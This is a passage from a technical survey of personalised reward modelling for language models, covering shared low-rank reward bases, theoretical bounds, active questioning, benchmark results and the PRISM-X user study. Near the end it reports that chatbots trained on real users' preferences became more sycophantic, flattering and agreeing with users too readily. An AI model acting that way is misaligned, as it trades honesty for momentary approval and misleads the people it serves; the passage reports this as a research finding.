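Learning the basis is the hard part, because the model multiplies it by user weights that are also unknown, and the fit can stop at a poor local optimum. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method, PReF. It starts from the few patterns that best summarise the table of who chose what, then refines them while penalising large weights. Once the basis is fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has no such local optima.

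PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and few datasets offer this. In PRISM, users' conversations don't overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models generate additional judgements.

### Weights without a fixed meaning

Suppose the basis consists of length and formality, and a user's weights are 2 and 0. This user seems to care only about length. If the basis is instead "length plus formality" and "length minus formality", weights of 1 and 1 give every answer the same reward as before, but the user now seems to value both functions equally.

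The same is true for any invertible matrix R, because

w_uᵀφ(x) = (w_uᵀR⁻¹)(Rφ(x))

Two analysts can therefore fit the same choices equally well and report different weights. The distances between users can also change unless R is a pure rotation. LoRe narrows the set of possible bases by requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, but several bases can still fit if no user lies at the extremes.

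Shenfeld and colleagues looked at the directions in which their data varied most, and had GPT-4 label each one after reading the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits they had used to build their simulated users. Such labels can help people understand the basis, but the directions are a convention, and the data can determine only the difference in reward between two answers for a given user.

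### What the theory requires

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove how well this can work when N people each make n comparisons and a new user also makes n. They bound the reward that the new user loses because the system was optimised for an estimate of their reward function. Without constants and a regularisation term, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

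C · √( k·log M / (N·n) + (k + log(1/δ)) / n )

C is larger when the compared answers poorly cover the kinds of answers the user would like best. Log M measures how many reward functions the model could represent. The first fraction is the error in the basis, which the N·n comparisons from all users help reduce. The second is the error in the new user's weights, which only their own n comparisons can reduce.

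For a matrix like LoRe's, log M grows with the number of parameters. In the example above, the shared basis has 40,768 parameters and the separate weights have 4,096,000. Park and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of √(k/n). Halving this limit takes four times as many choices from each user, however many other users there are. For a linear basis, the loss they can guarantee is about √k times this limit.

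The result for new users rests on these assumptions:

- Every user's true reward function is a weighted sum of the same k functions.
- The training users' weights are spread over all k directions.
- Two bases that predict nearly the same rewards for such users are nearly the same, up to a rotation.
- There are enough comparisons for averages in the sample to be close to the true ones.

The second assumption requires diverse training users. The squared weights, added up over users, must reach at least a fixed fraction of N/k in every direction. With 1,000 users and two functions, N/k is 500. If 990 users care only about length and 10 only about formality, each with a weight of 1, the total for formality is 10. The data then determine the length function well and the formality function badly, so a new user who cares about formality gets poor predictions. Without this assumption, the bound that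 Park and colleagues prove for existing users doesn't improve as more users join.

Diversity among users helps only when it lies within the k main directions that form the basis. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) also measures how much users differ outside these directions, and a shared low-rank model works best when those differences are small.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study how far a model's average error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. For a given model and many raters, the bound is roughly proportional to

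√( (V_within/n + V_between) / N )

V_within is how much the error varies from one choice to another by the same person, and V_between is how much people's average errors differ. More choices per person reduce only the first part. The usual benchmark of Reddit summaries has 20 people in its training data, and collecting more choices from each of them would not reduce the second part.

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different rater. But one two-way choice per person can't distinguish two opposed groups from an indifferent population, so learning the basis takes at least a few choices from each person. Beyond that, the practical advice is to recruit more people before asking the same people for more choices.

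### Inferring a user without fitting

In latent-variable models, a neural network called an encoder turns a user's choices into a list of numbers that describes the user, so the models don't have to fit new weights for each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an early example for RLHF, called VPL. Its reward model takes this list as an input along with the answer, much as PLUS uses a written summary. VPL adds noise to the list during training so that the reward model also learns sensible rewards for users who fall between those in the data.

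Extra choices may not help a model like VPL much. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on simulated users after 5, 10 and 20 choices. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. (In the text they describe these scores as a measure of how well each method predicts preferences, but in the caption they call them win rates.) Bose and colleagues found that VPL's description of a user hardly changed with more choices.

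Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with a shared basis of reward functions. Their method, VRF, turns each choice into an estimate of the user's position with a variance, then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice puts a user at 1 with a variance of 1, and another puts them at 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4 with a variance of 0.8. Each shared function also has a position and variance, and VRF gives more weight to the functions closest to the user.

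VRF also makes less confident predictions when the shared functions disagree. Suppose a user weights two functions equally, and one scores answer A 4 units above answer B while the other scores it 2 units below. A's average lead is 1 unit, so the Bradley-Terry model would predict that the user picks A 73% of the time, but VRF predicts 62%. On PRISM, VRF's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single reward function. However, the reduction in confidence depends on how evenly the weights are spread, so VRF treats a user who is known to value both functions equally like one whose tastes are still unclear.

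The encoder is also fast. Lee and colleagues report that it computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights. Both approaches also need time to process the user's choices with a language model.

### Learning where to start

A system has to assume something about a user before their first choice. Meta-learning trains this starting point so that a few choices are enough to correct it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this with Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which uses a basis of only two functions. Training repeats these steps:

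1. Give a training user the common starting weights w₀.
2. Adjust the weights with one gradient step on a tenth of that user's training choices.
3. Measure how badly the adjusted weights predict the user's other training choices.
4. Change w₀ and the shared functions to reduce this error.

MRM also gives more weight to users whose rewards are hard to learn. It multiplies each user's error L by F((L − c)/0.5), where F is the logistic function and c is the median error in the current batch. The multiplier is 0.73 for an error 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for an error 0.5 below it.

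The extra weight had little effect on PRISM. Accuracy for new users was 64.9% with it and 64.5% without it. For the worst-predicted tenth of new users, accuracy was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between random splits of the data.

The low accuracy for the worst tenth of users doesn't prove that they have unusual tastes. If MRM had a 65% chance of correctly predicting any choice by any user, and each user made ten test choices, its accuracy for the worst tenth would be about 37% by chance alone.

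*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses a simpler way to borrow from other users. For image generation, it splits a user's preferences into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. It penalises large deviations, so the estimated preferences of users who have made few choices stay close to the shared part.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from the same choices by adding unrated answers. The model predicts whether a user would like each answer, and is then trained on its confident predictions. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which choices between two answers to the same prompt don't provide. For example, rewards of 101 and 100 for the answers to one prompt and 1 and 0 for the answers to another predict both choices correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the preferred answer to the second.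 PerSPL therefore pushes the average reward of each compared pair towards zero. The added labels are still the model's own predictions, so training on a confident mistake about a user can reinforce it.

### How accurate are a few choices?

The table shows how often several of these methods correctly predicted the choices of new users, according to their developers.

| Method | Users | Choices from each new user | One reward function for all | Personalised |
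|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe | Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| MRM | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| MRM | Reddit summaries | 50 | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The simulated users were ideal for LoRe. Bose and colleagues made each user's reward a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, so the shared-basis assumption was true by construction. The users also made no errors and chose between the best and the worst of eight answers. The 93.3% result therefore shows that nine choices can be enough when the assumption holds and the questions are easy.

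Real users were much harder to predict than simulated ones. LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is the largest for real users, but when Cai and colleagues reran the method, it got 63.1%, slightly below their single reward function. VRF raised accuracy for new users from 90.5% to 95.1% in the most varied simulated population, but only from 60.2% to 61.6% on PRISM.

Barreto and colleagues also tested their model on a harder simulated population, in which each user liked or disliked each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 kinds of user. The model had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. After ten choices from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices correctly. Ten two-way choices can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, so no method could have identified everyone's tastes exactly. Accuracy was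 higher after 30 choices, and further choices helped only slightly.

Barreto and colleagues also tried adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, whose features were learned without data on who made each choice. With ten choices, this did no better than using no personalisation. They conclude that such features don't capture the differences between users. But the last layer probably also had far more weights than their basis of 32, and ten choices may have been too few to fit them.

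PReF's test with real people measured whether they liked its personalised answers. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights. The volunteers then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones on 15 further prompts, and preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of this preference may come from changes that nearly everyone likes. Showing volunteers answers personalised for somebody else would show how much.

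### Choosing the questions

A question is most useful when the system can't yet predict the answer. For a pair of answers whose features differ by Δ, PReF measures its uncertainty as

U = √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ), with H = βI + Σ p_s(1 − p_s)Δ_sΔ_sᵀ

The sum runs over the questions asked so far, p_s is the predicted probability of choosing the first answer in question s, and β is the penalty on large weights.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a user has compared ten pairs that differ only by one unit of length. If the user was about equally likely to choose either answer in each pair, each choice added about ¼ to H, so the entry for length is now 2.6 while the one for formality is still 0.1. Another question about length has an uncertainty of √(1/2.6) = 0.62, and one about formality has √(1/0.1) = 3.16. PReF would therefore generate two answers that differ mainly in formality for the next question. On PRISM with simulated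 judgements, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

A user's weights have no fixed meaning, so it can be better to choose questions that would improve the predictions that matter. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much information they are expected to provide about a user's answers to other questions. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first, so some users answer fewer questions than others.

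*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that first learns from other users which preferences tend to go together. If people who want short answers usually also dislike small talk, the system can then infer both preferences from one question, though it may be wrong about a user who breaks the pattern.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) combines demonstrations with comparisons to teach robots. If someone's demonstrations leave it unclear how much a feature matters to them, the robot focuses its questions on that feature.

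A system also needs to measure the uncertainty in its estimates. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate a range of plausible weights from a user's comparisons. Their 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. They simulated these users from the method's model and prior, so real users' weights could fall outside the intervals more often.

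### Demonstrations instead of comparisons

Researchers had already used the same ideas in IRL, usually for a robot or simulated agent that has to learn a new task. The mathematics also applies when each "task" is a user with their own reward function.

A flexible reward function can fit one or two demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong about everything else. To address this, *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a trained starting point, as MRM does. After training on many related tasks, a few gradient steps should be enough to learn the reward function for a new one. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, extend this approach to learn the reward function and the policy together. In simulations, the adapted policy quickly came to perform comparably to the experts on new tasks.

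*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) uses an encoder to infer a hidden variable from a single demonstration, as VPL later did from comparisons. The reward function takes this variable as an input. The training demonstrations don't need labels showing which ones belong to the same task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends this to large populations whose members affect each other, as drivers do in traffic.

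A single demonstration can reveal more about a user's reward than a single comparison can, because it contains a choice at every step. However, the 2025 method is designed only to find a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. As with potential shaping, such a reward function may predict the wrong behaviour after the environment changes.

When an analyst applies these methods to users, a hidden variable inferred from one trip may describe the driver's errand that day rather than their lasting tastes. To learn those tastes, the analyst would need several trips by the same person and would have to link them during training.

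### Tastes outside the basis and tastes that change

Suppose the basis contains only length and formality, and a new user cares about humour. If two answers differ only in humour, the model gives them the same reward whatever the user's weights are. If the funnier answers in this user's first few choices happened to be shorter, the weights fitted to those choices will wrongly give short answers a higher reward.

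More choices don't remove this error. Suppose a user chooses without noise, and the true and predicted reward differences between answers follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. The best possible accuracy is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the basis captures half of the variation in the user's reward differences, ρ² is 0.5 and accuracy can't exceed 75%. If it captures 90%, the limit is about 90%. LoRe's restriction on the weights can exclude more users. If every shared function gives the longer of two answers a higher reward, no combination of non-negative weights can represent someone who prefers the shorter one.

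A larger basis covers more tastes but requires more choices from each user. With 40 choices per user, PReF improved little beyond six functions. MRM gained almost nothing beyond two. But these results are for average accuracy, which barely changes when a function that matters to only 1% of users is added. An analyst who chooses the basis size this way will therefore tend to leave that function out, just as standard criteria for the number of types tend to merge small groups with larger ones. Checking predictions for each user can at least reveal the problem. If accuracy stays near 50% as a user's choices accumulate, their tastes may lie outside the basis, or they may be choosing at random. Repeating some questions would help distinguish the two.

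Changing tastes cause a different error. If a user picks short answers 30 times and then begins to prefer long ones, a model that counts all choices equally needs about 30 choices of long answers before it scores them higher. VRF's uncertainty would even fall in the meantime, because every choice shrinks its combined variance, including choices that contradict earlier ones. Using only the last ten choices would let the model adapt sooner, but would roughly triple the squared error of its estimates while tastes are stable. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

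Some apparent changes in a person's preferences are differences between situations. A person may want short answers at work and long ones about a hobby, so their choices seem to switch back and forth. The shared functions depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so one of them could represent this pattern if enough people in the training data share it.

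## How much does personalising gain with real people?

The best personalised reward functions predict real people's choices a few percentage points better than a pooled one, and many do worse. Besides accurate predictions, a company that personalises a chatbot wants users to prefer the resulting answers, without the chatbot becoming less safe or less capable. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

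### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, two of which don't personalise. Only one of its three datasets came from real people, and it contains comparisons of Reddit summaries by the five most prolific annotators. The other two are P-SOUPS, in which six simulated users have opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and Personal-LLM, in which eight existing reward models stand in for users.

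The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly with the most training data. P-RLHF, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, learns a list of numbers for each user. GPO is a network trained to infer a person's preferences from a few examples.

| Method | Reddit summaries (real) | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Personal-LLM (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no training on these users | 65% | 51% | 62% |
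| One pooled reward model | 64% | 49% | 74% |
| Pooled model that also receives the user's ID | 61% | 50% | 72% |
| Language model shown similar past choices | 49% | 48% | 51% |
| VPL | 64% | 62% | 74% |
| GPO | 59% | 51% | 81% |
| One reward model per person | 62% | 80% | 86% |
| P-RLHF | 68% | 86% | 88% |

A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline with the simulated users, but P-RLHF, which also learns from other users' choices, beat it by up to six points. In P-SOUPS, P-RLHF was 37 points more accurate than the pooled model, which did no better than guessing.

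With the real annotators, separate models did slightly worse than the pooled one. P-RLHF beat the pooled model by four points, but beat a general reward model that had never seen these people's choices by only three. Its advantage over the pooled model also depended on having a lot of data. With 1,000 training comparisons instead of 35,000, P-RLHF scored 57% and the pooled model 59%.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the users disagree. Always predicting the majority's choice would match 81% to 87% of each annotator's choices on the Reddit summaries, but only 51% to 59% in P-SOUPS. (The Reddit figures are probably a little high, because an annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.) All eight methods fell well short of 81% on the Reddit summaries, so many of their errors came from misjudging what most people prefer.

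### Why simulated users exaggerate the gain

Suppose two equally large camps want opposite things on a share d of all questions and agree on the rest. Each user gives their usual answer with probability p. A perfect pooled model is right with probability p where the camps agree and half of the time where they don't. A perfect personalised model is right with probability p everywhere, so it gains

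d · (p − 1/2)

If simulated users disagree on every question (d = 1) and always give their usual answer (p = 1), the gain is 50 percentage points. If real users disagree on a fifth of questions and give their usual answer 80% of the time, the gain is 6 points, and neither more data nor a better method could raise it.

Simulated users often disagree with each other more than real people do. In P-SOUPS, 98% of questions have at least 30% of users dissenting from the majority, compared with 27% of questions for the Reddit annotators. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent.

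Simulated users are still useful for checking whether a method can learn opposing tastes at all. The pooled model can't, and neither could GPO in P-SOUPS. But GPO's results also show that performance on simulated users can carry over poorly to real people. For new simulated users in Personal-LLM, GPO reached 83% accuracy after 30 choices, close to the 85% that separate models reached when trained on all the data. On the real annotators' choices, only the language model shown past choices did worse than GPO.

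### The best results on real choices

PersonalRewardBench, from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), is a harder test with real people. It contains choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, filtered to keep those that are difficult and depend on personal taste. The next table shows results from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) for models with 8 billion parameters.

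| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| One pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe descriptions of users | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one rating | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 24 ratings combined | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM is a language model that reads some of a user's past choices and describes what the user probably wants in the present situation. It then writes a list of weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The last row shows the result of combining 16 such ratings with 8 based on the preferences of similar users.

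P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 8.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.8 on PRISM, but not all of that lead comes from personalising. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer and averages many attempts, while the pooled model does neither. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on part of PRISM, in which OpenAI's o3 judged the answers with different information about the user. o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information, 63.3% with demographic details and 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave. Adding an inferred persona and the user's scoring priorities to those instructions raised this to 66.2%, a gain of 3.8 points over no information.

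Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found no gain on PRISM. Their pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, and the personalised ones between 52.8% and 74.3%. They also report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its claimed advantage over a pooled model, which casts doubt on the ten-point gain in the previous section. LoRe did beat the pooled model on Reddit summaries, by 82.6% to 73.7%. The new users there had about 100 choices each, compared with about 15 in PRISM.

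There is often too little data about a user to personalise for them. In the training data for SynthesizeMe, only 4,169 of 23,025 Chatbot Arena entries came from users with enough data.

### People who disagree with themselves

Even a perfect model of a person can't predict every choice if that person would answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

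If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, two independent answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a person gives their usual answer to each question 80% of the time, their repeated answers match 68% of the time. Someone who knew all their usual answers would therefore predict only 80% of their choices. The limit is lower if some questions are clear and others are toss-ups. With 36% perfectly clear questions and 64% toss-ups, repeated answers also match 68% of the time, but no method could predict more than 68% of choices.

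The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points, and other questions may be easier or harder. If the people in PersonalRewardBench are about equally consistent, P-GenRM's 68.1% on PRISM could be at the ceiling or 12 points below it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples of inconsistency in PRISM. In one, a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

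Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and how consistently people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Researchers rarely know how consistent people are because few datasets repeat questions.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoids this ceiling by using written personal rubrics to decide which answer is right. It reports near-perfect accuracy for an oracle and far lower accuracy for general reward models. This makes it a good test of whether a model can apply a known preference, but people's actual choices may not follow their rubrics as closely.

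### How different are people's preferences?

Small gains could mean that people want much the same things, or that the data don't reveal their differences. There is some evidence for both.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 language models and found no model that suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a person's favourite when shown alongside three random others, compared with 25% by chance. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model could win with one person and lose with another because it gave better answers on the first person's topic.

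*PEARL* (2026) measures disagreement in the same data by how much users' average ratings vary. The standard deviation is 11.5 points across 1,395 users. This is weak evidence that their preferences differ, because users who differ only in how strictly they rate would still prefer the same options.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested disagreement more directly, with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Everyone saw answers from the same set, including some written to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Most people's average choices lay near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people towards each extreme. Some of this spread must be noise, because each person answered only 20 questions, and people's averages would differ even if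 they chose at random.

The 21 language models in this study varied much less than the people did. Their answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. In most cases, when a model wrote four answers to a prompt, none of them expressed traditional values. A dataset built from such answers can't show who would have preferred a traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters for training. They had GPT-4o choose the answers in PRISM that best fitted a given value, then trained models on those choices. The trained models expressed the value hardly more than before. The researchers also told a model to write four answers with diverse values for each prompt. Models trained on choices among these answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Results from PRISM may therefore understate how much personalisation could achieve.

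The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. This makes it better suited to testing personalised reward functions, although the paper doesn't include such a test.

### Do better predictions lead to better answers?

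Training a separate chatbot for each user takes a lot of computation, so Rezk and colleagues tested a less demanding approach, reward-guided decoding. The chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the system picks the candidate with the best combination of the chatbot's probability and the user's reward.

They first checked how often this combined score was higher for the answer a user had preferred. Reward models that predicted choices better tended only weakly to do better on this check. The Kendall correlation between the two measures was 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and PRISM. So when two methods were compared, the one that predicted choices more accurately also had the more accurate combined score only about 54% to 66% of the time.

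To test the answers themselves, they built a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles. The system wrote a title for each abstract, and they scored its word overlap with the author's own title from 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the pooled reward model and LoRe both scored 46.0, although the pooled model had predicted 85% of the authors' "choices" and LoRe only 66%. The chatbot scored 45.5 with no reward model. It did best, at 48.9, when it was simply shown examples of the author's earlier work.

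The pooled reward model's results would have looked much better if measured by its own scores, which ranked the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. A reward model's scores are a poor measure of writing it has guided, because the system has already selected words for their high reward.

The title experiment is a weak test of prediction, however, because the "rejected" title in each pair belonged to another researcher's paper on a similar topic. A pooled model could often pick the right title by its fit with the abstract, without any information about the author's taste. The results also apply only to reward-guided decoding, and training a chatbot on the same rewards might work better.

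### A blind test with 530 people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years and asked them which chatbot answers they preferred. The 530 people who took part, from 52 countries, talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second was trained further on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third used P-RLHF to learn from the same data while adapting to each person. The fourth received a written description of the person, based on their demographics or a summary of their earlier ratings.

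| Chatbot | Share of first answers chosen as favourite | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personalising added only 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gain was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked the personalised and pooled chatbots first was not. When asked what they would hypothetically pay, people valued the personalised chatbot at 43 cents a week more than the ordinary one, and the pooled chatbot at 33 cents more. The earlier test of PReF with 28 volunteers did not include a comparison with a pooled chatbot.

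The gain from personalising may have been small for several reasons. PRISM has few choices per person, and its answers are rather alike. The pooled chatbot can also adapt to the topic, for example by learning what people who ask about religion usually want to hear. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, since 92% of participants said that the preferences they wrote down two years earlier still applied.

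The written descriptions made results worse mainly because those chatbots gave shorter answers, and people tended to prefer longer ones. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. The title experiment, where examples of a person's own writing helped, suggests that the form of the information matters. Kirk and colleagues caution that larger models may make better use of descriptions.

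The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the real people did. When they judged the real people's conversations instead, they ranked the pooled chatbot above the personalised one. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences. It identified a person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time from that person's conversations and 32% of the time from the simulated ones, compared with 25% by guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated participants of this kind can detect a large improvement that most people like, but they are too inaccurate to measure a small gain from personalising.

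### Costs to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. They started with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score correct, safe answers higher. They then trained it further on each dataset.

| RewardBench score | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
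| P-SOUPS, one model per person | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, one model per person | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| Reddit summaries, one model per person | 93% | 84% |
| Reddit summaries, pooled | 87% | 83% |

The pooled models lost more than the personal ones on all three datasets, so these figures don't support blaming personalisation for the losses. Training a reward model on simulated tastes that have nothing to do with safety or correctness seems to make it lose some of its earlier ability, whether or not it personalises. The separate models' largest loss was 20 points on ordinary chat questions, after training on P-SOUPS. With the real annotators, they lost nothing in safety or reasoning.

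In PRISM-X, the two chatbots given further training on real people's preferences became more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. They also presented themselves more as friends than as tools. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge scored them 0.5 points higher than the other chatbots for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for presenting themselves as friends. Users gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait, even when the answers were equally long. Pooled and personalised training both learn from this momentary approval, so neither avoids the problem.

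### Users with unusual preferences

Average accuracy can hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose again that two camps disagree on a fifth of questions and people give their usual answer 80% of the time, but one camp has only 10% of the users. A perfect pooled model follows the majority, so personalising raises the minority's accuracy by 12 percentage points but average accuracy by only 1.2.

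It is less clear whether real methods deliver that benefit. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on two simulated populations. In Personal-LLM, they defined the minority as the 15 of 100 users whose preferences the others shared least. In DSP, a dataset of answers in different styles, three minority styles each had 5% of the 500 users.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
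|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

In Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than the pooled model did. They can represent different preferences, but most of the data they learn from still comes from the majority. Training only on the minority's data at the end raised the minority's accuracy to 87% but reduced the majority's to 74%, so it isn't a good solution either.

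PAFO first trains such specialised models, then trains a single model to reproduce the reward differences that each specialised model assigns to its own group's answers. Group membership must be known during training but not afterwards. For the minority in Personal-LLM, PAFO predicted 14 more of the 300 test choices correctly than P-RLHF did. In a real population, developers would first have to identify the minority. Zhao and colleagues did not test PAFO with real people.

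A method can also be best on average without being best for the minority. In the study by Dong and colleagues, one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, P-RLHF 57% and a separate model 71%.

The evidence from real people is more reassuring but less direct. Zhang and colleagues divided PRISM users into 50 groups according to P-GenRM's descriptions of their preferences. The groups had between 18 and 930 samples. P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every sample did, so it was not noticeably worse for small groups. But if P-GenRM had mistaken someone with rare tastes for a typical user, that person would have ended up in a large group, so this comparison could miss such mistakes.

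### Evidence from behaviour

Almost all of these results come from ratings and comparisons. None of the studies cited here is a field experiment that compares pooled with personalised rewards learned from behaviour. The developers of Google Maps did not test personal reward functions. The route study described earlier did compare pooled and personal preferences, but on recorded trips. Preferences pooled by region predicted routes better than personal ones.

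PRISM-X hints that behaviour might give different results from stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which chatbot people wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched people's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. People sent more messages to the personalised chatbot than to the ordinary one, but did not send more to the pooled chatbot. Behaviour may reveal a benefit of personalising that ratings miss. But people may also write more because an answer was unclear or because they wanted to argue with it, and fitting a reward function to those logs would treat those messages as evidence of preference too.

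## What if one system must serve users with different rewards?

Even an analyst who knows every user's reward function may have to choose one policy for all of them. A search engine with room for one result has to respond to a first-time visitor's query for "panda" before it has learned anything about that visitor. Sometimes users share the outcome, as when a museum chooses what to display in a room that every visitor walks through. Developers may also want to give everyone the same answer even if they could personalise it. Shirali and colleagues mention cases in which a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences, and cite a 2024 article by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues on the bounds of personalisation.

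The developers then need a rule for combining users' rewards. Ordinary pooling of users' comparisons already applies one, the Borda count, but the result depends on which alternatives people compared. Shirali and colleagues found that, among 1,519 Pew survey questions, a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking of the answers for 306 and the top answer for 136.

### The case for the average

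A user's choices determine their rewards only up to an added constant. The constant rarely matters for a single user but can matter a great deal when a rule compares users' rewards. Suppose a child prefers the picture by 2 units and an adult prefers the article by 1. The last two rows of the table add 3 to both of the child's rewards, which changes none of the child's choices.

| Option | Child's reward | Adult's reward | Average | Lower of the two |
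|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Article | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Picture, child's rewards raised | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Article, child's rewards raised | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

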